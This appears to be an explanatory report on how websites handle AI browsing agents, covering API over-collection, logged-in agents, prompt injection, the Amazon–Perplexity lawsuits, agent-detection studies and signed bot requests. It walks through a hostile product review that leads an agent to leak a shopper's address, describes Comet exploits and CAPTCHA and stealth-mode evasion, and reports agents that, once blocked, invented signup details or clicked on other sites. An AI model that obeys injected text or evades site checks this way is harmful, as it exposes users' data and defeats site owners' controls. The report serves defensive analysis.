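1. A manager at the contractor connects an agent to the key and asks which customers seem likely to stop buying.
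2. The agent calls the function that lists customer numbers.
3. It opens the records one after another, at a rate of one every five seconds.
4. After about twelve days it has saved all 200,000 names, addresses and order histories in a file, and starts its analysis.

Each request uses a valid key to retrieve a record that the contractor may open, and the requests stay well below the rate limit. But the shop granted access so that staff could help customers who call, and it never agreed to let anyone copy all its customer records. The manager meant no harm, but a thief with the key could send exactly the same requests.

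Signature-based filters miss an agent that takes customer records through a working function because they check each request separately. A signature is a pattern taken from a known attack, such as part of a database command in a search box or the name of a hacking tool in a header. The agent's request for a customer's record contains no such pattern. It can be identical to the request a support worker's software sends when that customer calls, so a rule that blocked the agent would also block the support worker.

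The copying shows in the pattern of requests, so the shop could count how many different customers each key looks up. If the contractor's ten workers each open at most 80 records a day, a daily limit of 1,000 different customers would leave them some room and stretch the copying from 12 days to 200. But the limit would block legitimate lookups if a delivery van broke down and 3,000 customers rang at once. The shop could instead require an open support ticket for each lookup. This would tie access more closely to its purpose, but the shop would have to connect two systems, and an agent with permission to create tickets could create them itself.

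### Akamai's count of API attacks

Akamai reports that the share of API attacks involving "unauthorized workflows and abnormal activity" rose from 30% in 2024 to about 61% in 2025, and that the average daily number of API attacks rose by 113%. If both figures count the same attacks, then for every 100 attacks in 2024 there were 213 in 2025. Attacks in this category would have risen from 30 to about 130, and all others from 70 to about 83. The category's share would then have risen because these attacks increased, not because the others declined.

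The figures are shares of attacks, so they don't measure how much data attackers took. Akamai's list of key findings doesn't define what counts as one attack or when a workflow is unauthorised. The twelve-day copy of the customer database could count as one attack or as 200,000. The count also depends on what is treated as normal activity, and a more sensitive detector would find more abnormal activity even if attackers changed nothing. The doubling is some evidence that abuse increased, but not enough to conclude that abuse doubled.

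Akamai's data show that web attacks, including those on APIs, rose by 73% between 2023 and 2025. Attackers therefore seem to have added a method without giving up the old ones, although Akamai concludes that they are moving away from traditional web attacks. Akamai also found an average of 3,000 APIs per customer that contained sensitive data, 12% of which had security weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses would not prevent misuse of the other APIs.

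### Agents that hold a user's login

A site treats any request that carries a customer's login cookie as coming from that customer. An agent can send such requests by working inside a browser where the user has already logged in, as the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser does. Or the user can give the agent's operator a password, and the agent logs in from the operator's machines, as Meta's Muse does.

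Perplexity said that users' credentials stay on their devices and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Meta says that Muse puts credentials in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). These designs make it harder for an attacker to steal the password from the agent, but they don't limit what the agent can do after logging in. A typical shop session gives it access to the customer's address, past orders and saved card, even if the user only asked for a price comparison.

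The site also becomes less able to protect its customers. If thousands of people send the same cloud agent to a shop, thousands of accounts log in from a small group of addresses, which looks a lot like credential stuffing. Constantin reports that Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data. An agent has to read some account pages to do its work, so whether this counts as scraping depends largely on what the operator keeps afterwards, which Amazon can't see from its own logs.

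### How hostile text uses the user's access

Prompt injection, in which a stranger's text works as an instruction to an agent, is more dangerous when the agent is logged in. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to summarise the reviews of a kettle:

1. An attacker has posted a review which says that assistants must confirm the customer's delivery address by posting it as a question on the product page.
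2. The agent's software passes the reviews to the model along with the shopper's request.
3. The model mistakes the review for part of its task. It opens the account page, reads the address and posts it.
4. The attacker reads the address on the public product page.

The requests that reach the server look like a customer viewing their own account and asking a question about a kettle. Developers can separate commands from visitors' input in a database query, but they have no equally reliable way to do this for a language model. The model receives both the task and the page as text and has to determine which parts to treat as instructions.

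Hostile text on one site can also cause damage on others. Browsers normally stop one site's code from reading a customer's data on another site, but an agent with access to several tabs can read the data in one and type it into another. In August 2025 the browser company Brave disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Comet that let attackers reach data in other open tabs, according to Search Engine Journal. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes further cases cited in Amazon's complaint. In one, called CometJacking, attackers got data past Perplexity's protections by disguising it with a trivial encoding. In another, Comet followed an obvious phishing email to a malicious site and asked its user for their bank login.

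Such demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. Anthropic measured this for its own Chrome agent in August 2025, using 123 test cases that covered 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without safeguards and in 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, but the test was different. A company's tests of its own product may leave out attacks it hasn't thought of, and both agents and attackers have had a year to improve since then. Even at a 1% success rate, a hostile review read by 100,000 logged-in agents on a popular site would give the attacker 1,000 addresses.

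### Narrow permissions and confirmation

Since nobody can make an agent immune to hostile text, a site can reduce what a misled agent is able to do. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, lets a user authorise an agent without handing over a password or a full session:

1. The agent's software sends the user to a page on the shop's own site, which lists the permissions the agent wants.
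2. The user logs in there and approves or refuses.
3. The shop issues a token, a string that it links to those permissions and to an expiry time.
4. The agent attaches the token to each API request, and the shop rejects any request outside the permissions or after the deadline.

A token for the kettle shopper might allow the agent only to read reviews and fill a basket, for 30 minutes. The hostile review could still mislead the agent, but the shop would refuse to show it the delivery address. Short lifetimes also limit theft. At one record every five seconds, someone who stole a 30-minute token from the support contractor could copy 360 customer records before it expired. The time limit only helps if a person has to approve the next token, because automatic renewal would let the copying continue.

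Narrow permissions take work because the shop has to divide its functions into sensible groups and maintain an API for them. A task that runs overnight may stop when its token expires, and users may approve a long list of permissions without reading it. Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent allowed to read the delivery address and post questions can leak the address, so the shop should avoid granting both at once, even though some legitimate tasks need both. The shop can't apply any of these limits to an agent that works through the ordinary web pages with the user's full session.

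A site can ask the user to confirm an agent's sensitive steps, such as a payment, a new delivery address or a change of password. The site should write the confirmation message itself from the actual request, because a misled agent might describe a payment to a stranger as a refund. It should also send the message to a device that the agent doesn't control, because the agent can click "yes" if the message appears in its own browser.

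People will probably stop reading confirmations if they get too many, so a shop can reserve them for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. If an office's purchasing agent places 200 orders a day and each confirmation takes 15 seconds, someone spends 50 minutes a day approving orders. If only orders above $100 or to a new address need approval, and there are ten of those, the work falls to two and a half minutes. An attacker could then make many small purchases to the usual address without being noticed, which is a nuisance but seldom worth the attacker's trouble.

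### When the user agrees and the site does not

When an agent uses a token, the user has approved its access and the site has granted it. If the site refuses to deal with the agent, the agent can still act through the user's login. Whether the user's permission or the site's counts is then a legal question.

The main US law on this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, or by going beyond the access one has. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the precedent that seemed to favour sites, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a site can withdraw another company's access even if users have willingly given that company their passwords, and that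 the company breaks the law if it carries on after a letter telling it to stop.

Amazon sent Perplexity such a letter on October 31, 2025, and sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California law. It argued that agents on its site must identify themselves and that other companies had respected this. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, Amazon accused Perplexity of designing Comet to pass off its agent's activity as ordinary use of Google Chrome. Amazon (2025) also complained in the letter that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It added that Perplexity's failure to identify its agent hindered Amazon's efforts to manage these risks.

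Perplexity replied that people have the right to choose their own AI tools. It called the suit a "bald attempt" to block an agent that doesn't look at Amazon's advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies could be right about passwords, since Amazon complained about what Perplexity's terms allowed and Perplexity described what its software did. Amazon's interest in advertising doesn't make its security argument false, given that researchers had demonstrated attacks on Comet, but that interest suggests Amazon might object even to a perfectly secure agent.

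On March 9, 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever permission the user had given. The Ninth Circuit suspended the ban before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

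On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, on a different point. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that in the judges' view, the users accessed Amazon through their own computers and Perplexity did not access it. The digital-rights group EFF had made a similar argument in a brief to the court. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

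This ruling leaves the dispute over permission largely open. Because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, the judges did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' consent. They distinguished *Power Ventures* from this case without overturning it, so a company that accesses a site itself may still need the site's permission. They also limited the ruling to the CFAA's idea of access and to the facts before them. Muse browses from Meta's cloud rather than the user's computer, so Meta can't be sure the same reasoning would protect it.

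The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, compares the case with Ticketmaster's successful suit against the software company RMG in 2007. As Goldman understands the facts, ticket brokers used RMG's software to grab scarce tickets, and RMG relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's maker does for its users. At some undefined point, the maker rather than the user would become the one who acts.

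Users may now carry more of the legal risk. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Goldman sees a difficult trade-off in how easily such terms can be enforced. If enforcement is easy, people could face serious liability for visiting a site without studying its rules. If it is hard, a site that has clearly refused agents gets little of the legal help it may need against hostile traffic.

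On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused to give Amazon another chance to stop Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on September 21. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, and relied more on contract law than on hacking law, Constantin reports. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026).

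In the latest ruling, at the start of December, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon continue with its claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads, as Eslinger reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims. The August decision depended on users reaching Amazon through their own computers. If Perplexity's servers play a larger part in the mobile version, Amazon has a better argument that Perplexity itself accesses the site.

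Amazon may settle its dispute with Meta by agreement before any court ruling. The two companies are discussing a deal to let Muse into Amazon's shop, and the main issues are search results and advertisements, according to AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency*. Walmart and Best Buy are already Muse partners. A deal could give Amazon a say in how the agent logs in and what it may do, which a court ruling on access alone would not.

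## Detecting agents that do not identify themselves

Amazon's complaint that Comet's agent passed for ordinary Chrome raises a technical problem as well as a legal one, because a site can enforce its rules for agents only on those it recognises. Agents that don't identify themselves still leave traces in their network connections, their browsers and the way they type and click. In laboratory tests, these traces were enough to identify almost every agent. It is much less certain that a busy online shop could rely on them without turning away customers.

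Two studies from 2026 provide most of the evidence. Fayolle and colleagues built a test site with a clock and a short form, left one copy unprotected and put nine others behind different defences. From January 28 to February 24, they sent six browsing agents and six simpler tools to these copies, and visited them manually for comparison. Wang and colleagues used the flight, shop and forum site described earlier, where they ran 1,000 trials with each of seven agents and had 56 students do the same tasks. Both studies tested ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern.

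### Network addresses and the TLS handshake

A site first receives the visitor's IP address. Commercial databases list the network that each address belongs to and whether that network serves homes or a data centre. A shop has some reason to suspect a customer who connects from a data centre, because few human shoppers do.

This test catches some cloud agents and misses others. Fayolle and colleagues found that 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses belonged to data centres. For Skyvern and the ordinary cloud version of Browser Use, the share was 1 to 2%, because both services route their traffic through household connections. An agent running on the user's own computer has the user's address, so the address can't distinguish the agent from the user.

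Next, the browser and the server set up an encrypted connection using a protocol called TLS. The browser begins with an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. These lists differ from one program to another. JA4, a widely used fingerprinting method, condenses them into a short code. ChatGPT Agent's code begins with t13d2812h2, which breaks down as follows:

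1. "t13" means an ordinary TCP connection with version 1.3 of TLS.
2. "d" means that the message names the website the browser wants.
3. "28" and "12" are the numbers of encryption methods and optional features on offer.
4. "h2" means that the browser wants to use HTTP/2.

Two hashes follow, computed from the exact methods and features the browser listed. All 65 of ChatGPT Agent's visits produced the same code, which no other tool in the study produced. But OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which operated the Chrome browser on the researchers' computers, produced the same codes as the researchers' own browsing in Chrome. A JA4 code identifies the software that opened the connection, not who or what is using it. If the site is behind a CDN, the visitor's handshake is with the CDN, so the site gets the code only if the CDN passes it on.

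### Headers and browser properties

Once the connection is encrypted, the browser sends its request and headers. Any program can put a false browser name or version in its user agent string, but after the page loads, a script can check the string against the version it reads from the browser. Crawl4AI, an agent built mainly to extract content, failed this check because its header gave an older version than the script found. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, but signing is voluntary, and at least four of Wang and colleagues' seven agents don't do it.

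Scripts can also read the screen size, time zone, fonts, number of processor cores and other properties. Cloud agents often stand out because their operators run many copies of the same virtual machine. Both research teams found that ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, an odd combination for a home computer. Skyvern reported a New York time zone on a Mac where four other agents reported Los Angeles.

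Fayolle and colleagues measured how well a value v of some trait characterises a tool t with the score

V = P(v | t) × [1 − P(v | other tools)]

The score multiplies the share of the tool's visits that show the value by the share of other visits that don't. ChatGPT Agent's screen size appeared in all of its visits and in no others, so it scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. OpenClaw's most common JA4 code appeared in 59% of its browser visits and about 12% of other visits, so it scores 0.59 × 0.88 = 0.52.

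A trait can score high without separating an agent from people. OpenClaw's score, summed over all its browser's JA4 codes, is 0.86, but all of those codes also appeared when the researchers used Chrome. The comparison group contains many tools that resemble neither OpenClaw nor a person using Chrome, which raises the score.

Browser properties have the same weakness when an agent runs on its user's computer. On one Mac, Wang and colleagues recorded identical browser fingerprints for Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. A person using Chrome on that Mac might well have produced the same fingerprint.

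### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Behaviour gives a site information that the browser alone cannot. A script on the page can record when each key goes down and comes up, how far the page scrolls and where the pointer moves. The agents that typed with keystrokes did so much faster than the students:

| Visitor | Average time between keys | Average time a key stays down |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 ms | 97 ms |
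| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

At these averages, a student takes about 44 seconds to type a 200-character forum reply, while Claude for Chrome takes about 0.3 seconds. The students' timing also varied far more from one key to the next than Claude's did. Other agents pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent used Ctrl+V to paste even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

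Agents also scrolled in jumps. Some went straight to the element they needed, probably because they had read the page's structure, while others moved down in short bursts, as if checking a screenshot after each. The clearest difference was in mouse movement, because students moved the pointer in a continuous path, while the agents' pointers appeared at each click without moving in between.

These differences may come more from the software that operates the browser than from the language model. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that recognized software-generated clicks because they lack the stream of small events a physical mouse produces. It detected every agent session, even when the agent replayed recorded human mouse movements. It did not need the pauses while the model chose its next step, which the researchers had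 expected to reveal agents. But all the agent sessions came from one model, Claude, operating through one automation framework, and the researchers expect that agents controlling the computer in other ways would probably escape detection.

A developer can also change an agent's behaviour with an update. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint change during their study, probably because of an update. A site that relied on the absence of movement to detect agents would need to retest that method whenever a popular agent changed.

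### Rules that a bot can ignore

Besides collecting signals, a site can publish a robots.txt file, a text file at a fixed address in which the owner asks bots to stay away from certain pages. A shop might ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay out entirely and ask every bot to avoid its search pages, which are slow to generate. The file can't enforce these requests, so it works only on bots that download it, read it and comply.

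In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, none of the six agents obeyed robots.txt. Only Scrapy, a conventional scraping program, did, because its default settings enable this. Crawl4AI comes with its robots.txt check switched off. Ag

ents' developers may see the file as a request to crawlers that copy whole sites, not to software that fetches one page for one person. Many of the large AI companies' training crawlers do respect it, and publishing one takes a site owner little effort.

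A user-agent filter is stricter, because the server refuses any request whose user agent string is on a list. In the tests, it again stopped only Scrapy. The agents sent ordinary browser names, which a shop can't block without also turning away customers who use those browsers.

### CAPTCHAs and background checks

CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to keep programs out, such as reading distorted letters, dragging a puzzle piece or picking out pictures. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on uncluttered pages, and the other seven solved between 9% and 74%. Five of the eight solved nearly every distorted-text puzzle, so that type now offers little protection against a capable agent.

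Sites usually let visitors try again because people make mistakes. If each attempt is independent, an agent that solves 90% of puzzles gets through within three attempts 99.9% of the time, and one that solves 35% gets through 73% of the time. The agents did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the benchmark also checked whether their clicks and drags were a sensible way to solve the puzzle. That extra check is closer to behavioural detection than to a test of intelligence. Companies have released stronger models since then.

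Some newer services try to avoid puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score based on cookies, cursor movements and similar signals, and the site decides which scores to accept. Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser in the background and presents a challenge if it finds something suspicious. Both largely automate the fingerprinting described above, so they have the same strengths and make the same mistakes.

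### Six agents against nine defences

Fayolle and colleagues counted a visit as successful if the tool filled in the form and submitted it with a code that changed on every page load. They tested the agents in 16 set-ups, using different models and modes. The table shows how many of these set-ups, and how many of the six simpler tools, got past each defence.

| Defence | Simpler tools (of 6) | Agent set-ups (of 16) |
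|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 5 | 16 |
| User-agent filter | 5 | 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 0 | 4 |
| Anubis (proof of work) | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot filters | 6 | 13 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's filters | 0 | 10 |

OpenClaw passed every defence with both models it used, and Claude for Chrome with one of its two models. Each of the two combinations of defences stopped all six simpler tools, so these methods still work against ordinary scripts. Only the Prosopo CAPTCHA stopped most agent set-ups, and adding three other defences to it stopped no more.

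Even Prosopo's result may overstate how well it blocks agents. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the puzzle in 20 attempts because its safety rules forbid getting round such checks, and the researchers counted these visits as blocked. An attacker could choose a model that doesn't refuse. Cloudflare's filters probably did worse than they would on a real site, because they target traffic from known data centres and many of the test visits came from a university. The table also doesn't show how often each set-up succeeded. One version of Browser Use passed each part of the last combination separately but failed when the researchers put them together.

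Stealth modes are meant to make an agent look more like a person, but they often made agents easier to detect. Browser Use and Crawl4AI both passed reCAPTCHA v3 in their normal modes and failed it in their stealth modes. Browser Use's stealth mode sent its traffic from data centres with poor reputations. Crawl4AI's changed only some browser properties, which produced combinations that real browsers rarely have. However, both of Crawl4AI's stealth modes got past Cloudflare's filters, which had stopped its normal mode.

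Blocking an agent doesn't always end its visit. When the Prosopo puzzle stopped Skyvern, the agent sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly or tried to open an account with the CAPTCHA's maker using invented details. ChatGPT Agent sometimes went to the neighbouring test sites and clicked buttons there. A site that blocks an agent should keep its rate limits in place, because the block may set off a burst of requests.

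### How the classifiers scored

Both teams also trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled visits to tell which tool, if any, made a new one. Researchers usually report the results as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that really are agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

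Suppose a site has 100 agent sessions, and a detector flags 120 sessions, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.82. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. If the detector has to choose among several agents and "human", the researchers average the F1 scores for each possible answer.

A detector with high recall can still be useless if its precision is low. In one test by Choudhary and colleagues, a detector caught every agent by labelling every visitor an agent. A third of the test sessions came from agents, so its precision was 0.33. Its F1 score was 0.5 for agents and zero for both people and ordinary bots, which averages to 0.17 across the three classes.

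Fayolle and colleagues started 1,449 visits. Cloudflare blocked 61 before they reached the servers and technical problems spoiled five, which left 1,383. The team then excluded the simplest scrapers, which don't run scripts, and trained its classifiers on the remaining 1,370 visits. Accuracy here is the share of test visits that the classifier assigned to the correct source.

| Information used | Accuracy | F1 |
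|---|---|---|
| TLS handshake | 0.454 | 0.415 |
| Network address | 0.596 | 0.540 |
| Both of these | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Browser properties | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Everything | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The address and the handshake work much better together because they fail in different cases. Adding browser properties mainly helps with agents on local computers, which share their addresses and handshakes with people and with one another. With browser properties alone, the classifier had real difficulty only in distinguishing Browser Use's stealth mode from its ordinary cloud mode.

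Wang and colleagues' classifier, FP-Agent, labelled each visitor as human or as one of seven agents. It scored an F1 of 0.82 using 418 browser features and 0.9994 using 50 behavioural features. With both sets, it made no errors on the test data. The browser score was lower because three of the agents shared fingerprints, so the classifier often labelled Browser Use or Claude for Chrome as Atlas. Such errors matter less to most sites than confusing an agent with a customer.

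In a separate trial, the team switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. Cloudflare blocked Manus, probably because it identifies itself, and the other six agents finished their tasks. This isn't a fair comparison with FP-Agent, which had learned from hundreds of labelled visits by these same agents to this same site, while Cloudflare's free plan has to work on millions of unfamiliar sites and is aimed largely at crawlers. Neither team tested the paid products that a large shop would be more likely to buy.

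### Why the scores may not carry over

The classifiers may have learned to recognise the test setup as well as the agents. Fayolle and colleagues' human data consists of 40 visits they made themselves on two computers. The most distinctive screen size in those visits was 2560 by 1440 pixels, while for three agents on the same computers it was 1920 by 1080. Some of the human visits also used Firefox, which none of the agents did. A classifier could use these differences to separate the two groups perfectly and still misclassify a customer who uses Chrome on a smaller screen. The IP address was also a feature, so the classifier may have partly learned where the researchers ran each tool.

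Wang and colleagues had more human participants, but these were students working on their own computers, while the local agents ran on three laboratory machines. The students also used a separate version of the site, which had some data collection switched off to protect their privacy. If any of the features reflected that change, the classifier could have been distinguishing between versions of the site instead of between people and agents.

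Both teams set aside a fifth of their data for testing and trained on the rest. Neither says whether it kept all visits from one person or computer on the same side of the split. If a student's first flight booking was in the training data and the second was in the test data, the classifier had already been trained on that student's typing and browser, which makes the test easier than one on people who weren't in the training data.

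Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on an unfamiliar task by training it on two tasks and testing it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell from 0.9994 to between 0.63 and 0.80, so a classifier trained on how agents fill in a flight form is of limited use on a forum. With browser features included, F1 stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents ran on the same machines as in training, so F1 would probably be lower on a site with new tasks and new computers.

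Agents that weren't in the detector's training data will also visit a site. FP-Agent has to assign each of them one of its eight known labels, one of which is "human". Choudhary and colleagues measured a similar problem with four classifiers trained only on people and ordinary bots. Three of them classified between 30% and 39% of AI agent sessions as human. The fourth detected all the agent sessions, which the researchers attribute partly to coincidence. Adding agents to the training data solved the problem for agents of the same kind.

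The agents in both main studies mostly ran as their makers supplied them. A determined opponent can build one that is harder to detect. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes a custom-built agent that passed every check in the paper's own benchmark, although the timing between its actions still gave defenders a clue.

Detection also takes time. FP-Agent's scores from behaviour alone levelled off only after about three minutes of activity, by which time most of the agents had finished their tasks. With browser features added, one minute was enough. That may be fast enough for a flight booking, where the site can still stop the payment, but an agent that opens one product page, reads the price and leaves will have produced almost no typing or scrolling to analyse.

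### What a 1% error rate means on a large site

Even a detector that stays accurate outside the laboratory can wrongly flag many people, because most visitors aren't agents. Suppose a shop has a million sessions, 1% of them by agents, and a detector that catches 99% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It would flag 9,900 agent sessions and 9,900 human sessions.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
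|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| People | 990,000 | 9,900 |

Half of the flagged sessions belong to people, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.66. In a test with equal numbers of agents and people, the same detector would have a precision and F1 of 0.99. Both teams ran far more agent sessions than human ones in the laboratory, so their F1 scores are weak evidence of how many flagged sessions on a real site would belong to people.

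The share of wrong flags rises as agents become rarer. If agents make up 0.1% of the sessions, the detector flags 990 agents and 9,990 people, so ten of every eleven flags are wrong. Nobody has a reliable figure for the real share of agents. During a credential-stuffing attack, when perhaps half the attempts on a login page are automated, 99% of the flags would be right. A site can therefore act on the same detector's flags more readily on a login page under attack than on its home page.

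To keep innocent people down to 1% of those flagged, the shop in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Neither study tested enough people to show that a detector is this good. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n people is wrongly flagged is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. A detector that wrongly flags none of 40 human visits could therefore still have a false positive rate of up to 7%. For the roughly 109 human sessions in FP-Agent's test data, the limit is 2.7%, or about 27,000 wrongly flagged people in the shop's million sessions. Showing a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 human sessions without an error, ideally from as many different people.

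A shop can also give flagged visitors a second test before it acts. If that test has the same error rates, 9,801 agents and only 99 people fail both. These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two tests that both check for mouse movement will tend to flag the same people.

### People who look like agents

Some people are much more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. A blind person who uses a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud, typically navigates with the keyboard and may never touch a mouse. Someone who dictates text enters whole phrases at once. Someone with limited movement may use a switch that jumps from one button to the next. All of them lack the continuous pointer path or the irregular keystrokes that the classifiers treated as signs of a person. Password managers also fill in forms without keystrokes, so missing keystrokes are common even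 among people without disabilities.

The network and browser checks also mistake some people for agents. A person who uses a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another company's servers, may appear to be in a data centre. A privacy-focused browser may report a false time zone or hide its fonts, which creates the same kind of contradiction that revealed Crawl4AI. Unusual or old devices may be missing from the training data.

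It is unknown how often detectors mistake people who use assistive technology for agents. Wang and colleagues studied undergraduates, Fayolle and colleagues used themselves as subjects, and Choudhary and colleagues used recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. None of the three reports error rates for people who use assistive technology. If 1% of visitors use only a keyboard, a detector could wrongly flag half of them and still have an average false positive rate of 1%, provided the rate for everyone else is about 0.5%. Site owners should test a detector with such visitors before acting on its results, and report the error rate for them separately.

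CAPTCHAs are a poor way to let through people whom a detector has wrongly flagged. A picture puzzle shuts out many blind visitors unless the site offers an alternative, and an audio alternative doesn't help someone who is also deaf. Harder puzzles would stop more agents, but they would also stop more sighted people.

Correctly detecting an agent can also do harm. A customer with a disability who can't use a badly designed booking form may send an agent to fill it in, and a site that blocks all agents would turn that customer away. The site could instead let the agent continue at a limited rate and ask the customer to confirm the payment, as described earlier. People wrongly flagged as agents would then lose a few seconds rather than their purchase. A detector that is wrong half the time may be good enough for a mild response like this, but not for closing an account.

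### What fingerprinting costs in privacy

Browser traits detailed enough to reveal an agent can often identify an individual person too. The 56 students in Wang and colleagues' study produced 57 different browser fingerprints, although the most common one accounted for an eighth of the human data. Advertisers and data brokers can use fingerprints to follow people from site to site. Deleting cookies doesn't prevent this, because the fingerprint isn't stored on the visitor's computer and a site can measure the same traits again on the next visit.

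Behavioural data is even more sensitive. Typing rhythm varies enough between people that researchers use it to verify identity, and unusual movements could reveal a disability. A carelessly written script that records keystrokes might also capture passwords or private messages. More signals usually make a detector more accurate, so a site owner who wants fewer false positives has a reason to collect more data about every visitor, including the 99% who aren't agents.

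Site owners can reduce the loss of privacy. A script can send the average time between keystrokes without recording which keys the visitor pressed. The server can keep its classification of the visitor for the length of the session and delete the measurements it used. Wang and colleagues hashed their participants' IP addresses before storing them, but hashing alone is weak protection, since someone who knows the method may be able to hash every possible address and look for a match.

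The owner can also limit where the script runs. If a shop measures behaviour only at login and checkout, it collects much less information about people who are just browsing, but its behavioural check will miss a scraper that copies every price without logging in or checking out.

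## Signed requests as proof of an agent's identity

Fingerprinting helps a site recognise agents that pass for people, but some programs falsely claim to be well-known AI bots. To guard against this impersonation, an operator can now have its bots sign their requests. A site can then check where a request came from without collecting data about its human visitors.

### Impostors using AI bots' names

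On September 23, 2026, Fastly's customers received about 6.3 million requests that looked for private files and used an AI bot's name but came from outside its operator's known addresses. According to Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay*, nearly 10,200 IP addresses sent these requests, but about 1,600 of those addresses, almost all at one cloud provider, sent 94% of them. Most of the 1,600 rotated through the same dozen bot names. The most common names were those of bots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity, DuckDuckGo and the web archive Common Crawl.

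The main group worked from a list of 96 file names. Most were variants of ".env", a file in which developers often keep database passwords and API keys. A badly configured web server will give this file to visitors. The group reached more than 100,000 sites, so each site received fewer than 60 requests on average, too few to trigger most rate limits. Fastly counted only impostors that looked for private files, so the number of false claims that day was probably higher.

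Fastly explains that impostors use the names of known AI bots because some sites admit those bots automatically or give them looser rate limits. Using such a name takes one line of code, since the client writes its own user agent string. An honest agent that drives Chrome may also need to call itself Chrome instead of using its own name, because some pages display properly only for familiar browsers.

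Fastly caught the impostors by comparing their IP addresses with those that AI companies publish. This works well for a company that sends all its traffic from addresses nobody else uses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why smaller operators struggle to keep addresses to themselves. They usually rent machines from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and may later give them to another customer. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. If an operator lists addresses that it shares with other cloud customers, an impostor can rent a machine there and pass the check.

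### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google propose a protocol called Web Bot Auth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, adopted their draft on September 1, 2026. Under the protocol, the operator creates signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but can't use that key to create one.

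1. The operator publishes its public keys in a file at an HTTPS address that it controls.
2. The agent signs chosen parts of each request and includes the address of the key file.
3. The site fetches the file, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the right key.
4. The site checks the signature and its expiry time, and then decides for itself whether to answer, slow down or refuse the request.

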